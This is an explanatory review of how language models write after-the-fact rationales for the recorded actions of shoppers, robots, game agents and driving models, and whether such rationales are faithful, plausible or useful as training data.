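# Explanations that language models write for the actions of others, and their use as training data

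## What is a narration of another agent's behavior, and how is it used to guide a model?

A narration of behavior is a text in which a language model gives reasons for actions it did not take. The actions come from a record, such as a person's clicks on a website, the movements of a robot arm, the moves of a game-playing program, or the commands another language model typed into a terminal. These records usually show what happened but not why. Developers have a language model add the missing reasons, then use the result to teach another model how to act.

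Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, started with logs of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions but no reasons for them. They gave the pages and the customers' actions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it, rather than the customers, for the rationale behind each step. In their example, a customer looking at a list of clothes clicks the filter for "4 stars and up", and the model writes a first-person thought that the customer wants something comfortable and is therefore looking for high ratings. The team then trained smaller models on the pages, thoughts and clicks together to predict what a shopper does next.

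The customer here is the *actor*, Claude is the *narrator*, and the smaller model is the *student*. The text that gives the reason is a *rationale*.

A rationale may contain very little that came from the actor. The prompt that Lu and colleagues used stated that a customer who closed the browser window had found no product worth buying. About 86 percent of sessions (27,433) ended that way, so the reason given for the last step of most sessions came from the people who wrote the prompt. A customer who left because of an interruption gets the same rationale as one who disliked every product on the page. Lu and colleagues write that the rationales are "not intended to replicate the actual human thought process" but to improve prediction.

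### Basic terms

A *policy* is whatever maps situations to actions, whether a program, a trained network or a person deciding where to click. A *trajectory* is the sequence of a policy's observations and actions. *Imitation learning* means training a new policy to reproduce the actions in existing trajectories. With language models, developers mostly do this by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means adjusting a model that already handles language until it gives high probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) in the example texts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines *distillation* as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one.

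A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes ReAct, a common format for agents in which every step is a written thought followed by a command, such as "open the refrigerator". Fine-tuning a model in this format requires a thought for every action in the data.

Here *h* is everything the actor had seen and done up to some step, *a* is the action it then took, and *r* is the rationale. Plain imitation raises π(*a* | *h*), the probability that the student takes the recorded action in that situation. Imitation with rationales raises the product π(*r* | *h*) · π(*a* | *h*, *r*), so the student must produce the reason from the situation alone, and then the action from the situation and the reason. The narrator's rationales are called *action-conditioned* because it samples them from *q*(*r* | *h*, *a*),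 having already seen the action. The narrator therefore has an easier task than the student, which in use must write a rationale without seeing the action.

*Retrieval* is the other way to use narrations, and it does not change the student's parameters. The developer keeps the narrated trajectories in a searchable store. For each new situation, software finds the stored cases that most resemble it and puts them into the student's prompt as examples.

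### Why the reasons are missing

People do not write down why they click, so *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tried to collect real reasons with a browser plugin that logged what participants did on Amazon over four weeks. For certain kinds of action, the plugin had an 8 percent chance of opening a pop-up that asked for an explanation. This produced 604 reasons across 28,904 actions, and cleaning left 207 reasons across 5,856 actions. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, used the cleaned data to train a shopper simulator, which required a reason at every step. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the missing reasons, which covered about 96 percent of the actions.

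Robotics has the same gap. *ARC* (2026) added reasons after the fact to about 75,000 episodes from DROID, a dataset of robot demonstrations. It argues that a successful demonstration already holds the needed information, because the instruction gives the goal, the video shows how the scene changed, and the actions show what caused the change. That seems right for the goal and the means, but it is less clear that a recording also holds the reason for choosing one movement over another that would have worked equally well.

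When the actor is a commercial language model, reasoning text often exists but the company withholds it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, the company provides a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the raw text. Anthropic also shows users of Claude a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". A developer who has a good trajectory from such a model therefore has the actions but not the reasoning, and may ask a narrator to reconstruct it. Anthropic has accused the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of using Claude itself as the narrator, by asking it to write out the reasoning behind completed responses.

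### From record to training data

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, describe the whole process for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

The recorded trajectory contains the task instruction, each action, and the observation that followed it, so nobody has to rebuild or rerun the environment later. This is much of the appeal, since the environment behind old human records often no longer exists.

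**Showing the narrator the context and the action.** Zhu and colleagues give the narrator the history and the action, and hide everything that happened afterwards. Other projects let the narrator see later events. *EvoCUA* (2026), on agents that operate a computer screen, treats the path the actor took as known future information and calls the result hindsight reasoning. Hindsight may help a narrator see what an action was for, but it also makes it easy to credit the actor with knowledge the actor did not yet have.

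The simplest way to write a rationale is to prompt a general model. *CUA-Suite* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to annotate recorded human demonstrations on a computer screen. For each step, the model describes the screen, explains the reasoning, puts the action into words and reflects on the outcome. The annotation comes to almost 500 words per step, about 194 of them reasoning.

To train a narrator, Zhu and colleagues ran an open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 70,724 points along recorded trajectories. At each point, DeepSeek reasoned and chose an action, which did not have to match the recorded one. They then trained the narrator to produce DeepSeek's reasoning from the history and the action DeepSeek chose. Given any recorded action, the narrator writes roughly what DeepSeek might have written before choosing it, so the text reflects DeepSeek's habits of reasoning even when another agent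 took the action.

A more natural-looking alternative is to let an open model reason afresh from the same history and keep its reasoning only when it arrives at the recorded action. That reasoning at least came before the action in the model that wrote it. But Zhu and colleagues got an acceptable result on the first attempt at only 41 percent of steps, and 26 percent still had none after eight attempts.

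Long histories are also a problem for an action-conditioned narrator, because one short action has little influence among hundreds of thousands of tokens of context. *CoT-Factory* addresses this by computing the next-token scores twice, once with the action in the context (ℓ_c) and once without it (ℓ_u), and sampling from ℓ_u + *w*(ℓ_c − ℓ_u). Setting *w* = 2 doubles the action's effect on the scores. First-attempt acceptance rose from about 70 to 89 percent.

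**Filtering.** One tempting filter asks how probable the recorded action becomes once the rationale stands before it. Zhu and colleagues show candidates that beat the original reasoning on this measure while containing arithmetic errors or misreading the state of the task. Their own filter works in stages:

- Simple rules throw out rationales that are empty, cut off or repetitive, or that copy the action at length.
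- A language model judges whether the rationale could reasonably lead to the action.
- The rationale is split into statements of problems and plans, and a model checks each against the history for factual support, for arithmetic, and for plans that present a hoped-for result as something already observed.

A candidate must pass every check. If none of the eight candidates passes, the action stays in the data, but the student does not train on the reasoning for that step.

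All of these checks compare the rationale with the record, not with the actor's own reasoning, which existed for these trajectories but which the team had set aside. A rationale that passes is therefore *plausible*, meaning convincing to a reader, and free of errors the checker can detect, but it may not be *faithful*, meaning true to the process that produced the action. It could be a *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding reason made up to fit the action.

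Lu and colleagues join the pages, rationales and actions of a session into one long text and train the student model to predict the rationales and actions, but not the pages. In use, the student writes a reason and then an action that follows from it. A developer could instead store the same text for the model to retrieve.

### Think-aloud speech and self-explanation

Think-aloud speech can read exactly like a narration, but it comes from the actor, during the action or just after it. The pop-up answers that Wang and colleagues collected for *OPeRA* are similar. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but in both cases they are reporting on a decision they made. Lu and colleagues gave their narrator some real think-aloud sessions as examples. These show how shoppers talk, but not why the customer in a given narration clicked a particular filter.

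A model can also explain its own output. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues told various models to pretend to be a shopper, predict the next action and give a rationale for it. Because the model is explaining its own choice, it might have *privileged access*, which is information about its own workings that an outside observer, such as a narrator of another agent's behavior, lacks.

### The *Frogger* studies

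Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues proposed an early version of the idea in *Rationalization* (2017). They defined "AI rationalization" as explaining an agent's behavior as if a human had performed it, and they tested it on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to get past traffic and cross a river on floating logs. They wrote that the method gives up accuracy for speed and that its output need not reflect how the agent really decides. They defended this by arguing that people do much the same. Someone without full access to the reasons for an action will come up with something plausible when pressed, and listeners accept this as some insight into the speaker's mind.

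Twelve players talked aloud while playing, producing 225 pairs of action and utterance. The team used these to write a grammar that could generate many more sentences, then trained a translation network to produce a sentence from a move and the states before and after it. The network's output matched the correct grammar rule in 69 to 80 percent of test cases, depending on the map, while always using the most common rule scored at most 20 percent. These scores measure how well the network predicts what a person would say in that situation, not whether it explains why the agent moved.

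Fifty-three people then imagined living under a protective dome while robots fetched their food, and watched three robots behave identically. One robot gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed utility values. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot first most often and the robot with utility values last most often, and all the differences were statistically significant. One participant felt able to "get into" the rationalizing robot's mind. But learning agents choose their moves using quantities like utility values, so the least popular robot probably came closest to showing how it made its choices.

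Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) replaced the grammar with real speech in the follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*. Their version of the game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it into a microphone. The team trained a network on over 2,000 explanations from sixty players, and it could produce rationales for any agent whose states and actions it was given. They wrote that such rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process". *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, a workshop version of the study, omits the word "necessarily".

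In the main user study, 128 people rated rationales for five moves on confidence in the character, human-likeness, adequate justification and understandability. They rated the network's rationales higher than sentences drawn at random from the players' explanations, which Ehsan and colleagues admit is a low bar, but lower than the human explanations that three researchers had picked as the best. The moves came from human players, so none of the rationales explained a machine's decision, and the ratings could measure only plausibility.

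Another 65 people compared two versions of the network, one that received only the squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. They preferred the second version's fuller rationales, by 48 to 15 on confidence and by 46 to 17 when the robot had just made a mistake. One participant expected to use the rationales to find and fix the faulty step in the robot's reasoning. That would be risky, because the network was never given the robot's reasoning.

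Ehsan and colleagues intended their rationales for human readers, and no model learned to play *Frogger* from them. Later methods did train models on written reasoning. In STaR, a model trains on reasoning that it wrote with the correct answer as a hint. In ActRe, a language model supplies the reason for an action that an agent has already picked. Embodied chain of thought teaches robot policies to write out reasoning before they move.

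## Can a narrator know why someone else acted?

People who watched the *Frogger* robots liked rationales from a network that had no access to the robots' reasoning. A narrator could still get an actor's reason right, but only if something in the record, or in what the narrator already knows about such actors, favors the true reason over the others that fit the action.

### Convincing, true and useful

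In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should judge whether an explanation is plausible separately from whether it is faithful. They are writing about models, but the distinction applies equally to a person or a robot controller. Once a student model learns to write explanations of an actor's behavior, its text could be faithful to the actor's process or to the student's own. In this section, "faithful" means faithful to the actor. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) warns against confusing the two processes, because a model may really use its written reasoning to predict a person's choice even though the person reasoned differently.

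*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) traces the term *confabulation* to neuropsychology, where it refers to the coherent, confident and false reasons that patients with certain brain lesions give for what they did. The patients believe these reasons, so they are not lying. Calling a language model's output confabulation does not require deciding whether the model believes anything.

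A rationale is *useful for training* if a student that learns from the actions and the rationale together acts better than one that learns from the same actions alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also treats usefulness as a separate property, though for human readers trying to reach a goal.

These made-up cases show how the properties come apart:

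| What produced the action | Rationale | Plausible? | Faithful? | Useful for training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A timer closes a robot's gripper after two seconds, just as a cup arrives | "The cup is within reach, so I close the gripper" | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same timer | "Two seconds have passed" | Hardly | Yes | No |
| A shopper closes the browser because the doorbell rings | "The doorbell rang" | Yes | Yes | No, the student sees only web pages |
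| The same shopper | "None of these shirts suits me" | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A game program moves left because its network scores left higher | "Left scores 0.62 and right 0.58" | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if the student can learn to estimate the scores |

The rationales about the cup and the shirts are confabulations. A student would still learn more from the one about the cup than from the true explanation, because closing the gripper when the cup is within reach also works when the cup arrives late.

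Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful. In it, software highlights random words of a text when a model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decides.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, found a gap between plausibility and faithfulness in real models. They had four language models classify texts and then name the words that supported the answer. They also identified important words using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an answer back through the network. They measured plausibility by comparing both selections with words that people had marked, and faithfulness by masking the selected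 words and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. The traced words hardly overlapped with the people's choices, but masking them had about as much effect as masking the words the models had named.

### The argument for doubt

The case against trusting a narrator has three premises:

1. The narrator sees the situation and the action, but not the process that led from one to the other.
2. Several reasons would have produced that action in that situation.
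3. Among the reasons that fit, the narrator writes the one that reads best.

If all three premises hold, the narrator would have written the same rationale whichever of those reasons was the real one, so the rationale is no evidence about the actor. The argument is valid, but how well each premise holds depends on the actor and the narrator.

Narrators differ in what they see. A narrator that sees only the context has to guess the action too, so a wrong theory of the actor often leads to a wrong prediction. A narrator that also sees the action loses this check and can justify whatever action it is given. Wang suggests testing for this by giving the narrator an action that the actor did not take. If the narrator defends it just as well, the quality of its original explanation was not evidence that the explanation was true. People have the same weakness. Wang cites a 2005 experiment by Johansson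 and colleagues in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched.

Some narrators also see later events, which can mislead them as well as help. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 people to chat with AI models and privately note why they sent each message and how they felt about each reply. One user wanted a quick meal before the gym and was delighted with the detailed answer. The user's next message mentioned not having a microwave. When GPT-5.4 had to guess the user's reaction to the answer and could see that next message, it made up a complaint about the answer.

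An example from the same data illustrates the second premise. A learner asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, and then "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 guessed that the learner wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. The learner was worried about being arrested and about having an accident while learning alone. Both reasons fit the question. Three frontier models' guesses about users' reasons averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means partial overlap with the reason the user gave.

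More records of behavior can narrow the possible explanations. The mathematics comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to recover an actor's reward function (how much it values each outcome) from its behavior. Infinitely many reward functions can fit one actor's behavior in one environment. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to recover the reward function, except for its scale and an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching several actors in one environment also works, for instance if they share a reward function but discount the future at different rates.

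Amin and Singh assume that the actor always does what is best for its goal. They also cannot rule out that the actor has no preferences and just happens to behave as if it had some.

People do not always act optimally, and inferring their goals is much harder without assuming that they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an actor by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy π = *p*(*R*). Even an observer who knows π perfectly cannot infer *R* from it alone, because any reward function is compatible with π given a suitable planner. A chess player who wants to win and plans well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. Preferring simpler explanations does not help, because the reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*) is about as simple as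 the original. Some absurd pairs are simpler still, such as one in which the actor values only doing exactly what it does.

This result conflicts with an assumption that, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness make: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two chess players are a counterexample, since they make the same moves but reason differently. The difference may not matter for training a student to play chess, because both players would demonstrate the same moves, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what a player was trying to do.

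In practice, nobody believes that the player wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to assumptions people share about how others plan, which observation alone could not supply. A language model trained on human writing has presumably learned many of these assumptions. So when the actor is a person, a narrator can often dismiss reasons that the mathematics alone cannot rule out.

Even people find it hard to tell the remaining reasons apart. Psychologists measure this by having someone rewatch a recorded conversation and report what they were thinking at various points, and having others guess those thoughts. In Hodges and Kezer (2021), *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, 326 white American students guessed the thoughts of nine men from the Middle East and averaged 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guesses that stayed close to what the man was saying aloud were more accurate.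 So were guesses that drew on generalizations about Middle Eastern men, although Hodges and Kezer had predicted the opposite. Knowing someone well does not guarantee accuracy. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men guessing their partners' thoughts earned about 20 percent of the possible points, on a somewhat different scale.

Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, name three things that improve such guesses: familiarity with the person, accurate general knowledge about people of that kind, and the person's own words. A language model reading a click log has much of the general knowledge but usually little or none of the other two. It should therefore be better at guessing the typical reason for a click than a particular customer's reason.

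On the third premise, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback rewards convincing explanations and may work against faithful ones. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It studies a system that recognizes emotions and names the facial movements behind its judgment. The component that writes the rationale receives the system's internal record of those movements. When the researchers deleted a movement from this record, the component stopped mentioning it only 6 percent of the time. It had learned which movements usually go with which emotion and named those instead, so access to the real causes was not enough to make the text follow them. The researchers fixed this by making the component very unlikely to name a movement that was absent from the record.

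Still, the most plausible-sounding reason is sometimes the true one. In Brandl and Eberle's study, the words that people marked were overall about as faithful to the models as the words the models named themselves, even though the people knew nothing about the models. But the comparison included only texts that the models had classified correctly, where people and models may well rely on the same words. We shouldn't expect the same result for an actor that behaves less like a person.

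Some actors may not have reasons that can be put into a sentence. A robot controller can turn thousands of numbers into motor commands without anything inside it that corresponds to "the cup looks slippery". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nobody has reliable data on which model decisions match concepts that people can understand. They consider a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. For the controller, "it grips harder when the object is heavier" could be a fairly faithful summary, while saying that it worries the cup might fall would not be.

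### A car slows near a junction

The second premise is easier to assess with numbers. A recording shows a car slowing near a junction where the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose for now that the car's policy is one of two kinds: it brakes only for red lights, or it brakes only for pedestrians. Before watching, the observer thinks the red-light policy three times as likely, so the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Either policy would slow the car here with probability 0.95. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on probabilities, says to multiply the old odds by the ratio of those two numbers:

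P(light | slows) / P(pedestrian | slows) = (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.95 / 0.95) = 3

The odds stay at 3 to 1, and a hundred more recordings with both a red light and a pedestrian would not change them.

A narrator that always writes the more probable reason will write "because the light is red" every time. If the observer's starting odds were accurate for a large collection of cars, the narrator is right about 75 percent of them. But a student trained on this text never sees a pedestrian given as the reason, although a quarter of the cars slowed for one.

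Suppose a second recording shows the same car at a green light with a pedestrian crossing. The red-light policy slows the car with probability 0.05, and the pedestrian policy with probability 0.95. If the car slows, the odds for the red-light policy become 3 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.16, so the pedestrian policy has a probability of 86 percent. If the car does not slow, the odds for the red-light policy rise to 57 to 1. Either result helps distinguish the policies because only one possible cause is present, whereas even a hundred ambiguous recordings would not.

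A more realistic observer would also consider a third policy, braking for either lights or pedestrians. Suppose the starting probabilities are 60 percent for lights only, 20 percent for pedestrians only and 20 percent for either. After the car slows at the green light, they are about 7, 46 and 46 percent. The last two policies are still equally likely, so the observer needs another kind of case to tell them apart. If the car also slows at a red light with nobody crossing, the probability that it brakes for either rises to 83 percent.

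Even then, it is not obvious what to write for the original recording. The car would still slow for the light if the pedestrian were gone, and for the pedestrian if the light were not red, so removing one cause at a time would make it look as if neither mattered. The accurate rationale is that each was enough on its own, but a narrator looking for a single reason is unlikely to write that. NVIDIA's labeling rules for choosing causes in the data for its Alpamayo driving models come up later, with other work on cars and robots.

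A developer can create the missing case for a driving program in a simulator, but someone working from recordings of human drivers has to find it in the data, and it may not be there.

### Labels written after the action

Timing matters as well, because an actor cannot have used a rationale that did not exist yet. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, work out the consequences for driving instructions. Let *S* be the situation before the driver acts, *A* the path the car then takes, *L* an instruction that someone speaks beforehand, and *L′* a label that someone writes after watching the recording. The notation do(*L′* = *ℓ′*) means that someone sets the label to *ℓ′* by hand, instead of merely observing that it is *ℓ′*. Then

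P(*A* | do(*L′* = *ℓ′*), *S*) = P(*A* | *S*)

Changing "turn left" to "turn right" in the file does not move the car in the video. Yet the label still predicts the turn, because the person who wrote it may have seen the turn:

P(*A* | *L′* = *ℓ′*, *S*) ≠ P(*A* | *S*) in general

Both statements also apply to rationales. A rationale can make the recorded action almost certain without naming anything that caused it. This is one reason to distrust a filter that scores a rationale by how probable it makes the action, which Zhu and colleagues decided against using.

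An instruction that comes before the action can influence the driver, and the quantity of interest is then P(*A* | do(*L* = *ℓ*), *S*). But the order alone does not prove influence, because a driver who already knows the destination may turn left with or without the passenger's "left here". Martinez-Sanchez and Greer therefore do not infer the effect of an instruction from their recordings. Doing so would require, among other things, that *S* include everything that influenced both the instruction and the turn.

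A model trained on labels written after the actions may still learn to follow language, because in training the label is part of its input and the action is part of its output. A developer can check by changing the text and seeing whether the model's action changes to match.

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer ran this check on four open driving models, before and after fine-tuning them on drives that Google Maps had guided. They used 321 approaches to 117 intersections. For each, they froze the camera images and the car's recent motion at 15, 5 and 0 meters from the stop line, then asked the model for every legal maneuver, including ones the driver had not made. Their measure is

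Gain = 100 × (Acc_cf − Acc_∅)

Acc_cf is the share of requests for a different maneuver that the model's predicted path carried out. Acc_∅ is the share of those same requests that matched the path the model predicted without any instruction.

Fine-tuning raised the gain of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super from 8 to 31 points at 15 meters, and from 2 to 18 points at 5 meters. At the stop line, Alpamayo carried out only 4 percent of the requests. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-Drive followed 78 percent of requests at 15 meters and 89 percent at 5 meters when they included a discrete command, but only 43 and 34 percent when they consisted of a sentence alone. Impromptu VLA hardly responded to instructions, even after fine-tuning.

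Most of this would not have shown up in ordinary prediction error. On separate drives with a passenger giving directions, fine-tuning reduced the models' path error by 23 to 59 percent, and much of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the directions. The fine-tuned Alpamayo 2 Super was off by an average of 0.693 meters with the directions and 0.686 meters without them.

These experiments concern instructions, not reasons. A model that obeys "turn right" might ignore "because the road ahead is closed." The instructions in the training data also came before the turns, so the results do not show what a model would learn from labels written afterwards. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer had four people write such labels for the recordings. They planned to train identical models on the two kinds of text for the same videos, but had not completed that comparison when they published.

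### Ways to test a rationale

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a minimum standard: a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Asking readers whether a rationale sounds right does not meet this standard for faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Sun reviews the main alternatives for language models, and related work adds a few more:

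- Delete the parts of the input that the explanation calls important, and see whether the decision changes.
- Edit the input so that the decision changes, and see whether the new explanation mentions the edit.
- Plant a hint that sways the answer, and see whether the chain of thought admits to using it.
- Change or cut the chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes with it.
- Make the model unlearn what one reasoning step contains, and see whether its answer changes.
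- Compare the text with the model's internal activity.
- Give the explanation to a reader, and see how much better the reader predicts the actor's behavior in new cases (*simulatability gain*, which the next section covers).
- Hide the action, and see whether a reader can recover it from the rationale (*action reconstruction*, which comes up later with retrieval).

An explanation that passes one of these tests may fail others. Sun trained models to do better on particular tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, and the gains did not consistently carry over to other tests. Each test also has its own flaws. Deleting words, for example, can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data, and the decision may change for that reason alone. Recovering the action is an especially weak test of faithfulness, because a confabulation written to fit the action will usually pass.

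Several of the tests also cannot be used on narrations. Changing the chain of thought or unlearning one of its steps requires a model that wrote its own reasoning, so these tests suit the student but not the actor. Deleting or editing the input requires an actor that can act again, which is possible with a game program but not with a shopper from last year's records.

For human decisions, Wang recommends evidence that matches the claim. Eye movements could support or contradict the claim that a customer was drawn to the price. To test the claim that someone fears losses, a researcher can present the same gamble as a gain and see whether the choice changes. When only old records exist, Wang would usually treat the rationale as a hypothesis. Wang also suggests testing narrators on artificial actors with known decision rules, so that a researcher can compare the narrator's reason with the rule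 that produced the action.

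## How accurately do models explain the choices of other AI systems?

AI systems are good subjects for testing how often a language model correctly identifies the reason for an action, because researchers can rerun these systems in new situations and sometimes wrote their rules themselves.

### Turning a controller into rules

In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the moves of two software agents on a simulated rescue mission. The agents move through a grid of twenty rooms. One, a medic, can treat victims, and the other, an engineer, can clear rubble, which sometimes hides a victim. Neither agent produces language, so an explanation must be based on what the agent saw and did.

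The obvious way to inform the narrator is to show it examples of the agent's earlier moves. The team compared this with a less direct method, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, describe more fully:

1. They train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, to copy the agent.
2. For the move they want to explain, they follow the tree from its first test down to the action, and keep only the tests along that path.
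3. A template turns the path into text. GPT-4 receives this text together with a description of the environment, some example explanations and the action, and writes the explanation.

In symbols, the tree is

π̂ = arg min over π in Π of E[ *L*(*s*, *a*, π) ]

where Π is the set of trees the researchers allow, the average runs over situations *s* and actions *a* of the real agent, and *L* is a penalty for disagreeing with the agent. A tree that trains only on the agent's own runs has a weakness. One small mistake can take it into a situation the agent never got into, where it has nothing to copy. The researchers therefore use an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the tree act, records what the agent would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and trains the tree again on the larger dataset. This requires an agent that they can still run. The first version of the method trained the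 tree on recorded runs alone, so it could also work on old records.

Suppose the engineer moves east. If the tests on the path only check which rooms the engineer has explored, GPT-4 can infer that the engineer is exploring and ignoring any rubble in view. If the path also tests for rubble, the engineer may be on its way to clear some. The prompt includes a note that an important feature missing from the path may not have mattered to the agent.

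One reason to doubt these explanations is that the model writing them never sees the process behind the action. A decision path only partly solves this problem, because it shows how a decision tree reaches the action, and a tree could match every move of a neural network while relying on different tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the path contains rules the agent "may have reasoned with".

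### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

Each agent in the larger 2023 study followed one of three strategies. Some cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, some explored every room first, and some walked a fixed route and ignored everything else. GPT-4 received either the decision path, a sample of the agent's raw situation-action pairs, or nothing about its behavior beyond the current observation. The researchers then checked by hand whether GPT-4's explanation identified the strategy, and asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next move from that explanation.

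The most informative cases are moves that fit both the rescue-first and the explore-first strategy, where only the following move would differ. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Measure | Decision path | Raw pairs | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identified the strategy, rescue-first agent, ambiguous move | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Identified the strategy, explore-first agent, ambiguous move | 90 | 0 | 0 |
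| Predicted the next move, explore-first agent, ambiguous move | 90 | 5 | 30 |
| Identified the strategy, fixed route | 80 | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted the next move, fixed route | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| Identified why the agent made that move, fixed route | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that an agent on a rescue mission would rescue people at the first opportunity. When a move fitted both this strategy and exploring first, GPT-4 never recognized the explore-first strategy. On other moves, raw pairs showing the agent's actual behavior helped. GPT-4 recognized the strategy in 40 or 70 percent of cases with the pairs and in 20 or 40 percent with neither the pairs nor the path, depending on how close the agent was to its goal. Ten people who later questioned GPT-4 about the agents often also started by assuming that an agent would rescue people at the first opportunity.

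The results for the fixed-route agent show why correct predictions are weak evidence of a correct explanation. GPT-4 identified from the raw pairs that the agent kept moving north and south, but not why. It still predicted the agent's next move better from those pairs than from the decision path.

When the rescue-first agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next move correctly 40 percent of the time with the path and 75 percent of the time with raw pairs. The path contains the tests that produced the current move, and these are little help in predicting what the agent will do after it reaches the goal.

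Most of these percentages rest on 20 samples, so small differences mean little, though 90 against 0 is hard to explain by chance. A bigger concern is that the success with trees may not carry over to other settings. A follow-up, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), reports that the behavior came from policies with hand-written rules, which provided the correct explanations to compare against. A decision tree should copy a few hand-written rules easily, but it may copy a large neural network much less well. The method does not work at all on unstructured input such as camera images.

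### Invented facts

In the first 2023 study, the team checked 30 explanations per method for hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. GPT-4 hallucinated significantly less when given the decision path than when given raw pairs. But it was given only five raw pairs, because no more fit in its context window. Today's models can read far longer records, so the comparison probably overstates how badly raw pairs would do now.

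In the larger study, between 0 and 15 percent of explanations based on the path contained a hallucination, depending on the agent and the situation, compared with about half of those based on raw pairs. For the fixed-route agent, the rates were 5 percent with the path, 57 percent with raw pairs and 30 percent with neither. GPT-4 made more false statements with raw pairs than with no examples because its claims were more cautious when it had none.

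Forty participants then made 1,106 comparisons between pairs of explanations, each time choosing the one that better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations based on the path to those based on raw pairs, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. Hallucinations in the raw-pair explanations did not significantly affect their choices. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether participants missed the invented facts or noticed them and did not mind.

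In the 2025 follow-up, 29 people tried to flag errors in the explanations, but their flags were not significantly related to where the errors were. Participants also predicted the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. Their odds of being right were about 14 times as high with path-based explanations as with raw-pair explanations, and about 4 times as high as with no explanation. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with raw-pair explanations than with none.

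Yet the participants showed no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a raw-pair explanation did not match the agent's strategy but had accepted it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. This is a good reason not to select explanations for a training set based on readers' approval.

Neither study found a general link between hallucinations and prediction accuracy. This is plausible because an explanation can misstate which room a victim is in and still identify the right strategy.

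### Checking explanations against exact answers

Checking explanations by hand is slow. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) automates part of the work with a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach and calculates exact probabilities. The checker needs a complete mathematical description of the environment, including the chance that each action leads to each next state.

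For a state *s*, let *V*(*s*) be the highest probability of eventually reaching the goal. The value of taking action *a* first and acting optimally afterwards is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *V*(*s′*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. Here is a made-up case on a slippery grid. Moving right succeeds with probability 0.8 and leads to a square from which the agent can reach the exit with probability 0.9, but otherwise the agent slides into a hole. Moving down always works and leads to a square with a value of 0.75. So *Q* is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for right and 0.75 for down. If the exit lies to the right, "it went right because that was its best chance of getting out" would sound sensible, and it would be false.

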